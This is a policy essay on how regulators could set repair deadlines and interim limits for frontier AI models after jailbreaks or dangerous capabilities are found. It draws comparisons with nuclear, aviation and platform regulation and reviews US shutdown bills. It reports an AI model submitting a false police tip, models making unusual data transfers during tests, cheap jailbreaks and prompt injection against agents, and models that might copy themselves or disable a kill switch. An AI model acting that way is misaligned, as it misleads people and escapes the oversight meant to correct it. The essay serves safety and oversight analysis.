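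The best evidence that repairs last comes from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against the new model and found no material loss of protection. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced a successful exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, though a new search found further jailbreaks. OpenAI ran these tests itself. Astra had also received new training to resist jailbreaks, so the results don't show how long the old patches would have held on the old model.

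Repeated repairs can still make attacks harder. By the end of the 2025 work on biological safeguards, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it triggered many automatic warnings in the process. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. This is a good reason to judge a repair by how much harder it makes the next attack, as well as whether it stops the last one.

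### Harm that takes weeks to notice

A remediation window starts when someone finds the fault, but harm can start much earlier. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported on the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. A more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person during those two months.

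AISI noticed a problem in its own tests faster. OpenAI reports that on July 28 AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers by AI models, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The models had therefore been active for longer than that.

The time at risk is the time to detect a fault plus the time to repair it. If a developer takes 60 days to notice a fault and 30 to fix it, people are exposed for 90 days. Cutting the repair to one day would reduce the exposure to 61 days, while cutting detection to one day would reduce it to 31. As with a nuclear plant's standby pump, a strict repair deadline achieves little without frequent checks.

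OpenAI now monitors Astra's tool use when the model is working for customers as well as for OpenAI's own staff. The monitor checks for actions outside the user's instructions and can pause the conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the model instead of approving each step. For some requests sent by customers' software, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the task automatically.

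### Copies that nobody can repair

Developers cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and according to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, notes that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

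Removing the ability itself might work better. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and largely preserved other abilities. However, its effect did not necessarily last when someone else trained the model further, so an attacker with the right data may be able to restore the dangerous ability.

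Stolen weights create the same problem for a closed model, because a new classifier on the developer's servers doesn't affect the thief's copy. Withdrawing the model from customers doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights remain on the company's machines. They are safer only if the company also deletes spare copies or restricts access to the remaining ones.

Open models also limit what a withdrawal can achieve, and in cybersecurity their lag behind closed models has shortened. AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

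Strong safeguards can provide what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare for a capability before attackers can cheaply use it. Even four months could be valuable if hospitals and software companies used them to fix their systems. But withdrawing the model from those organizations too would waste much of the buffer.

### Customers who build on the model

Withdrawing a model usually becomes more expensive the longer people have used it. Companies write software around it, train staff to use it and stop maintaining the tools it replaced. OpenAI itself built always-on agents, called "dots", that run on Astra, and added information about them to the system card on September 29, 26 days after the release. Withdrawing Astra in October would have affected those agents as well as everyone using the model directly.

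This favors developers that release first and repair later, because each week of use strengthens the argument against withdrawing the model. It is also a reason to decide quickly, as the Commission did when TikTok's rewards scheme was only weeks old.

A fallback model makes withdrawal less disruptive. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 request on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does for Fable 5. If a similar switch worked for every request, customers would have a less capable service during a withdrawal instead of none. Some software would still fail, because the fallback model may be unable to do tasks that the newest model can barely complete.

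### What defenders lose

Security teams use the same abilities as attackers, so they would lose the most from a withdrawal. Astra completed 7.4% of a set of requests for help with red-teaming (attacking a system to test its defenses) with ordinary access, and 76.9% with the vetted Daybreak Blue access. With the vetted access, it also completed every task that involved finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities. A team that lost this access would have to do more of the work by hand or use a weaker model.

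But most security workers never had full access. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and bug-bounty work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit such tasks to trustworthy users. When Fable 5 went offline, defenders outside the approved group lost a model that already blocked some of their most useful requests. The approved organizations that lost Mythos 5 lost more. This suggests that a regulator could avoid much of the damage to defenders by suspending only the public version and keeping vetted access in place.

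OpenAI argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 does more good than harm because its tests suggest the model is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected systems. It acknowledges that this gap may shrink as models improve. The argument is plausible for GPT-5.6 but weaker for Astra, which can turn unknown flaws into working attacks without help. OpenAI also earns money from broad access, so someone else should check whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

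Partial restrictions also block some legitimate use. In SecureBio's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful requests, and Astra refused far more. But the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. A biologist who asks 100 harmless questions of the kind SecureBio used would see about five refusals instead of one. That seems reasonable for this much extra protection, and far less disruptive than losing the model altogether.

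### Where users go instead

People who lose access to a model will mostly switch to another, which may be less safe. FAR.AI could develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain for $24 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Some of the working attacks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Withdrawing Claude Fable 5, which withstood every attack in the same tests, would have left the weaker safeguards on other models unchanged.

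FAR.AI expects an attacker who meets a refusal to try several models. The least protected capable model therefore matters most, but this also limits how many attackers a withdrawal can displace. Attackers who only want the easiest model to misuse are probably using a weakly protected one already. A withdrawal mainly displaces those who want an ability that only the most capable model has, and who would have to settle for a worse alternative. The case for withdrawal is therefore strongest when the faulty model can do something its competitors can't.

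Withdrawing a model can also make honest users less safe. A web page can contain hidden instructions meant to take over an AI agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A customer who had to go back to the older model would face about 18 times as many successful attacks under the same conditions. If the fault in Astra were a jailbreak that only helped attackers with one narrow task, withdrawing the model could leave its ordinary users worse off.

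### Would firms test or report less?

If every serious finding led to a shutdown, developers might run fewer or easier tests to avoid such findings, or keep the results to themselves. This effect is hard to measure because firms rarely disclose which tests they skipped.

The incentive to hide a result is easier to work out. Suppose a withdrawal would cost the firm V, and the chance that someone else will discover the fault is q. If that happens, the firm loses V anyway and also pays a penalty P for having hidden the fault. Reporting it is then the cheaper choice only if:

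P > V × (1 − q) / q

Suppose withdrawing a model costs a firm $100 million, and a firm that hides a failed evaluation has a 50% chance of being discovered and forced to withdraw the model anyway. The penalty for hiding the failure would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. The maximum under California's frontier law is $1 million per violation. With a $1 million penalty, reporting would be less expensive only if the chance of discovery were above 99%. But if the firm expected a partial restriction costing $1 million instead of a full withdrawal, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough at the original 50% chance. The costs and the chance of discovery are invented, and the example ignores the firm's reputation and its staff's wish to prevent harm. It shows that a milder response to a report can greatly reduce the penalty needed to encourage reporting.

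Other industries offer some support for the worry that the threat of a shutdown leads firms to conceal faults. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction to an MCAS failure, and the Irish regulator used TikTok's disclosure about data in China against it in court. Neither case shows how often firms conceal faults or whether the threat of a shutdown was the cause, and Boeing had other reasons to keep quiet.

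The evidence from AI so far points the other way. Four private firms began testing GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks on June 3, 2026, and continued for more than a month, so most of their work came after the government forced Fable 5 offline. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in the model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a program for security researchers to submit new jailbreaks. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, even though this meant delaying the release.

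These examples are encouraging, but both companies were under close scrutiny and wanted the government's trust. A less prominent developer might have reacted differently. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 bypass, also sells access to the model through its cloud service. The next customer in that position might also react differently, because it knows that a report could take one of its own products off the market.

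Voluntary cooperation with government testers seems the most vulnerable to a policy of withdrawing models after failed evaluations. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without some of their guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards and access to its monitor's reasoning. AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, partly thanks to such access. If each universal jailbreak had led to a model's withdrawal, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stop offering this access.

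Outside tests that need no special access would continue even if the developer didn't want them. FAR.AI compared four companies' models under identical conditions, and a developer can't prevent such a comparison by testing its own model less. But outsiders who see only the finished product find fewer flaws, and they find them later, when attackers can also use it.

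## What the cases share and what rules would suit frontier models

A good rule for frontier models would limit harm during a repair without making the consequences of a failed test so severe that developers stop looking for faults. Comparing the nine cases shows which parts of a remediation window tend to go wrong, though none of them offers a rule that a regulator could copy unchanged.

| Case | What started the window | Time allowed | Limits in the meantime | Who verified the fix | At expiry |
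|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American state privacy laws | Notice from the attorney general | 30 to 90 days | None | The attorney general's office | Possible fine |
| European data protection | A regulator's order | None for ChatGPT in Italy, five months or more for Meta and TikTok | A ban on ChatGPT, none for Meta or TikTok | The regulator, partly from the firm's reports | A new agreement rescued Meta, and a court paused TikTok's deadline |
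| Boeing 737 MAX | The first crash | No limit | A procedure for pilots | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing | No expiry date |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Tesla's decision to recall | No limit for the whole fleet | No sales of unrepaired new cars | Tesla, then NHTSA | No expiry date |
| Nuclear plants | The plant's discovery of the fault | Usually 8 hours to 14 days | Restrictions on taking other equipment out of service | The plant, by testing | Automatic shutdown |
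| European platform law | The Commission's decision against X | 60 or 90 working days to propose changes, then six months for some of them | None | An outside auditor, for some changes | Possible daily fines |
| Claude Fable 5 | An export-control letter | None | Complete withdrawal | Anthropic and CAISI | No end date |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own tests | No limit (27 days in practice) | No release, tighter internal security | OpenAI, after some outside tests | No release until OpenAI was satisfied |
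| EU AI Act | Talks with the Commission | Set case by case | Optional | The Commission, if it chooses to test | Possible fine, restriction or recall |

### Reversible and irreversible harm

Regulators mostly set deadlines where the harm was small or reversible. Few people suffer, for example, while a firm adds a missing paragraph to its privacy policy. Where the harm was permanent, stopping first or imposing strict interim limits worked better. The FAA grounded planes with the suspect door plug in 2024 and let the first of them fly again in three weeks. In 2018 it had relied on pilots to handle the MCAS fault, and 157 more people died. X left Grok's image tool running with partial restrictions, and the tool kept producing sexualized pictures of real people.

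Nine hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, and some fit it badly. Italy blocked ChatGPT over faults that were mostly reversible. The US government stopped Fable 5 first, but nobody has shown that this prevented an attack. OpenAI could hold back Astra with fairly little disruption because no customer had it yet.

Windows also worked better when the firm lost something by delaying, as OpenAI did in Italy but TikTok did not. Interim limits therefore give the firm a reason to finish the repair, and they reduce the harm in the meantime.

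The nuclear license is the only arrangement in the table that settles the time limit and the consequence of missing it before anything breaks.

### Options between full access and shutdown

A developer that hosts its own model has many more choices than an airline with a faulty plane. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort these choices into five groups:

- limits on users, such as blocking some accounts or keeping access only for an approved list
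- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- limits on capabilities, such as filtering answers, shortening the text a model can take in at once, or stopping customers from training it further
- limits on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on browsing the web
- shutdown, from taking the model off the market to deleting it, or a ban on bringing it back before an independent review

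Developers can combine these measures. A cap on prompts would slow a disinformation campaign, which needs a lot of text, but would do little against someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. Filtering answers suits that case better. None of these measures works for open-weight models, so O'Brien and colleagues leave those models out.

They illustrate the choice with two invented incidents. In one, a company raises its cap on prompts, and people use the model to run agents that destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past a company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company withdraws its model from everyone, including approved customers, because the attackers could hack those customers'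 accounts. It tests the repair before restoring service and may have outsiders certify the result.

A regulator should therefore let approved organizations keep a faulty model only if their accounts are hard to steal.

Most of these options need preparation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow the developer to restrict service, fallback systems for customers who can't do without it, and a named team with the authority to act. They also note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either.

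Relying on one interim measure is risky. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends several layers of defense, as in nuclear safety. Two independent measures that each stop 70% of attacks would together stop 91%. But a single cause can defeat several layers at once. When an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its nuclear bombs began its detonation process. The breakup and fall disabled three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only the last one held. Two safety classifiers trained on the same examples might similarly fail together.

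### How long could a window be?

The reactor formula can be turned around to give a time limit:

t = B / r

B is the risk budget, the largest added chance of a catastrophe that the regulator will accept during one repair. The added yearly risk, r, is the extra chance of a catastrophe if the fault stayed open for a year, and t is the time allowed, in years.

Suppose the budget is 0.1% and the fault adds 2% a year (both numbers are invented). The developer then has 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

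| State of the fault | Added yearly risk | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, with no interim measures | 2% | 18 days |
| Secret, with interim measures that cut the risk by 90% | 0.2% | 6 months |
| Public, which raises the risk tenfold, with no interim measures | 20% | Under 2 days |
| Public, with the same interim measures | 2% | 18 days |

The limit has to change when the facts change. If someone publishes the technique on day 10 of the 18-day window, the developer has used just over half of its budget. The rest would last about 20 hours at the new rate, so a developer that kept to the original date would use several times its budget.

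The choice of budget is political. The NRC's usual limit for a single outage is one in a million, which is a thousand times stricter than 0.1% and would allow this developer 26 minutes. The regulator would also need an annual limit, as with reactors, because ten repairs at 0.1% each would add about 1%.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows r, because AI has no long failure record like the nuclear industry's. Suppose 20 frontier models had each run for a year without causing a catastrophe. We could then rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk per model above about 14%. Showing that the risk is below 2% would take about 150 model-years without a catastrophe, and by then the early models would be a poor guide to the new ones. If experts could say only that r is between 0.2% and 20%, the formula would allow anything from two days to six months.

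Attackers also react to the repair. A criminal who reads about an unpatched jailbreak may try it that evening and may look for a way around the interim measures, whereas a pump's failure is not timed to coincide with its twin's. A rate estimated before the announcement could therefore be badly wrong the day after.

### What a regulator could measure instead

The formula is still useful for showing which way a time limit should move. To set the limit itself, a regulator could rely on things that testers can observe:

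- what the model can do with the bypass that other available models can't
- how many hours or dollars it takes a tester to reproduce the bypass
- whether the technique is public
- how many accounts have tried it each week
- what share of fresh attempts the interim measures stop

The regulator could publish a default time limit for fixing each kind of fault and shorten it automatically if the fault becomes more dangerous. For example, a 30-day limit could drop to two days if a technique for exploiting the fault appeared online. These defaults would rest on judgment, as the NRC's completion times partly do, but developers could plan for them.

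A count of accounts misses attackers the developer fails to detect, so a low count may only mean that the developer's monitoring is poor. An outside tester should therefore check a sample of the developer's records, and should also report how many harmless requests the interim measures block.

### Rules for four situations

The table gives one possible set of rules. The time limits are judgments, and a regulator might reasonably halve or double them.

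| Situation | What stays available, and to whom | Who verifies the fix | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a capability threshold before release | The model, for a small group of staff and outside testers under tight security | An outside tester, against pass marks published beforehand | No deadline, and no release until the model passes |
| A developer finds after release that a model had crossed a threshold | Ordinary uses for everyone, the dangerous function only for vetted users | A government institute or licensed tester | After 30 days, the public moves to an older model |
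| Someone finds a narrow bypass | Everything, for everyone except accounts that misuse it | The developer, with outside spot checks | After 30 days, the developer blocks the affected type of request |
| Someone finds a universal bypass | If it is cheap or public, the affected subject only for vetted users. If it is costly and secret, everything, with closer monitoring | An outside tester, using the original attack and new variations | After 14 days, the public loses the model if the bypass is cheap or public, and otherwise the affected subject |

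Before release, waiting hurts no existing customers, so a deadline would only push the developer to declare the work finished. The independent review that O'Brien and colleagues list as a condition for redeployment would be suitable at this stage. The rule should apply as soon as the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying the finding. OpenAI restricted Astra at that point.

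Internal work that doesn't yet meet the tighter security rules should stop until it does.

A crossed safety threshold is harder to handle when the developer discovers it after release, because customers already depend on the model. The model is as dangerous as it was before the discovery, but announcing the finding might increase the danger because attackers would learn what to try. The developer should therefore restrict the dangerous function first and then announce the finding, ideally within hours. It also has to secure the model's weights.

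If the danger is in cybersecurity, defenders should keep vetted access. If it is biological, the approved list should be much shorter, because far fewer people have a good reason to keep access.

A narrow bypass rarely justifies taking anything away from honest users. The developer can do the first check itself, because blocking one known technique is fairly simple and a mistake would do limited damage. But someone else has to confirm that the bypass is narrow, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. If the bypass turns out to work more widely, the rule for universal bypasses should apply immediately, without a new 14-day window for each discovery.

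The response to a universal bypass should depend on how easily people can find and use it, not on whether one exists, since AISI has found one in every system it has examined. The developer should start a repair if the bypass took experts days of work with special access, and should close the affected subject to the public the same day if anybody can copy the bypass from a website. This applies only to models with dangerous capabilities that need safeguards.

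A reasonable pass mark for the outside test would be that finding a new universal bypass takes at least as much effort as the developer's published standard requires.

### A Chinese deadline for retraining

China came close to adopting a remediation window for AI models in 2023. In April its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI. If a provider found that its model had produced forbidden content, or users reported it, the provider would have had to filter the content and, within three months, retrain the model or use similar methods to prevent it from generating the content again.

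The final measures, published that July, dropped the three-month deadline. Providers must act promptly to stop the content, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report it to the authorities.

The draft sensibly combined an interim measure with a deadline for the permanent fix. But it mainly concerned illegal content, and its three-month deadline would be far too long for a public jailbreak of a model that can write cyberweapons. Providers also can't guarantee the result it required, because a retrained model may still produce the same content when the prompt is worded differently. "Promptly" avoids requiring an impossible promise, but it leaves the provider unsure how long it has.

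### The American shutdown bills

Members of Congress introduced two bills in July 2026 that would let the government stop a frontier model. The bills differ a lot in what the government would have to show first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with steps from slowing a model to switching customers to an earlier version. These measures closely resemble those O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Companies that disobey an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

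The department could issue such an order only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths through unintended behavior. The bill expressly excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or other structured testing, so a failed evaluation would never be enough for an order. This protects developers that test honestly, but it means the government would have to wait until the fault caused an incident outside testing.

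The bill has few rules for how an order ends. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would be denied if the department didn't answer within five days. The order would stay in force while the request was pending. The department would verify that the company had obeyed the order, but the bill sets no test for whether the fault is gone and no date for lifting the restriction. Its only cure period gives companies 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects.

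The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes much closer to a complete remediation window. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could limit the order to certain users, uses or channels.

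Before a provisional order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the fault. If the danger was too urgent, that chance would come after the order. The bill doesn't specify how many days the developer would get. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

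These rules would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaints in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the government had enormous power but no coherent framework for using it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

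But the default at expiry is the opposite of a nuclear plant's. If the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses and the model returns to service, even if the developer hasn't fixed it. That protects companies from an indefinite suspension by a hostile or inattentive government, but it also leaves the public dependent on a new office doing difficult technical work every 90 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing little to set up that office.

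A fairer default would depend on what the order restricts. A full suspension should lapse unless the government renews it, because users lose so much while it lasts. A narrow restriction, such as limiting exploit-writing to vetted users, could stay in force until the developer passes an outside test.

The high bar for an order also leaves a gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that the government would see a lot but could "still only act on large events". Most narrow bypasses would fall below the bar, which seems right. But a universal bypass that takes little effort might too, if the government couldn't show that a catastrophe was impending.

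### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would handle less urgent faults through independent verification organizations, private testers with a government license. If a verifier decided that a developer's safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would have seven days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response was good enough.

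Three weeks is short compared with the months X had to propose changes to its checkmark. But under the bill, the verifier would judge steps the developer has taken "or intends to take", and the timetable sets no deadline for finishing the repair. The government could order another assessment to check whether the developer had completed it. Setting a firm date for that second check would improve the bill more than any change to the first three weeks.

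The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need such a verifier. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would need only an audit of whether it follows its own framework.

Verifiers would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would agree to certify a frontier model. The government could still revoke a verifier's license for approving a model that proved unsafe. But the developer chooses its verifier, so a strict one may get less business. Having the government assign verifiers at random would remove much of the pressure to be lenient.

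### Licenses and safe harbors

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a licensing scheme that would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It also proposes common risk levels, with an action fixed in advance for each. At the third of the four levels, a developer that couldn't reduce the risk enough would not be allowed to deploy the model. If all companies used the same levels, one could not sell a model under a looser definition while another paused an equally dangerous one. The paper's example rules cover deployment and further development but not a fault in a model already in use, so a license would also need repair conditions like those in a reactor's license.

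Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier American proposal for federal testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is easy to apply, but models below it may become equally capable as training methods improve.

A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if the firm meets certain conditions. The Texas AI act protects firms that discover a violation through their own testing, but doesn't clearly require them to fix it. A better version for frontier models would protect a developer from fines if it reported the fault within a few days, applied interim limits and passed an outside check before the remediation window expired. It shouldn't protect the developer from orders to restrict the model, or from claims by people who were hurt. The developer would then have a good reason to report, while the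 regulator could still act at once.

Reporting rules alone don't create a remediation window. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, PYMNTS reports. A regulator needs that information, but the bill's deadline doesn't apply to repairs.

None of these bills was close to becoming law by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Saxena reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill by the end of the year, according to a news report on his website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

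### Would fixed windows be too rigid?

Any fixed remediation window will be too long for some faults and too short for others. Developers may also use the whole window when they could finish sooner, or rush out a weak patch on the last day.

These are serious problems, but leaving the window's length open has had worse results, as with the 737 MAX and Tesla's recall. A fixed window can work as a maximum, with shorter limits when the danger rises and extensions for developers that can justify them. Someone outside the company should decide on extensions, based mainly on the harm the model could do in the extra time. Developers have little reason to release a weak patch if they can meet the deadline only by passing an outside test.

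A default length for the remediation window also helps the regulator, which would otherwise have to argue with the developer about timing during an emergency, when the developer knows far more about the repair.

### Would automatic shutdown do more harm than the fault?

When a reactor shuts down, other plants can usually replace its electricity, but hospitals and banks that depend on a frontier model may have no equal substitute. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about continuity for businesses. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that mandatory switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent.

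Automatic shutdown after any public universal jailbreak would also let a competitor or a hostile government disable an important American service by finding one and posting it.

These arguments are convincing against an automatic shutdown of the whole model, but much weaker against an automatic restriction. When a window expires, the default could be to block unvetted users from the dangerous subject, then move the public to an older model if that doesn't work. An attacker who posted a jailbreak could then cost the developer some business but couldn't cut off a hospital's access to the model. A complete shutdown would need a human decision, except perhaps where harm is already under way and spreading too fast for people to meet and decide. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest automatic triggers for fast failures and manual ones where careful deliberation is possible.

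The restriction should still be automatic, because a regulator that has to justify each step will tend to wait. A developer that thinks the restriction is a mistake can appeal while it is in force.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. A graduated rule can specify all three in writing before a fault appears.

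A kill switch isn't guaranteed to work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. This risk matters little for an ordinary jailbreak, where the danger comes from people using the model on the developer's servers. But if a model acts against instructions, the risk is a reason to restrict it early, while the controls still work, and to test those controls regularly. Developers could move a small share of their traffic to the fallback model every few months as practice, then publish how long the move took and what broke.
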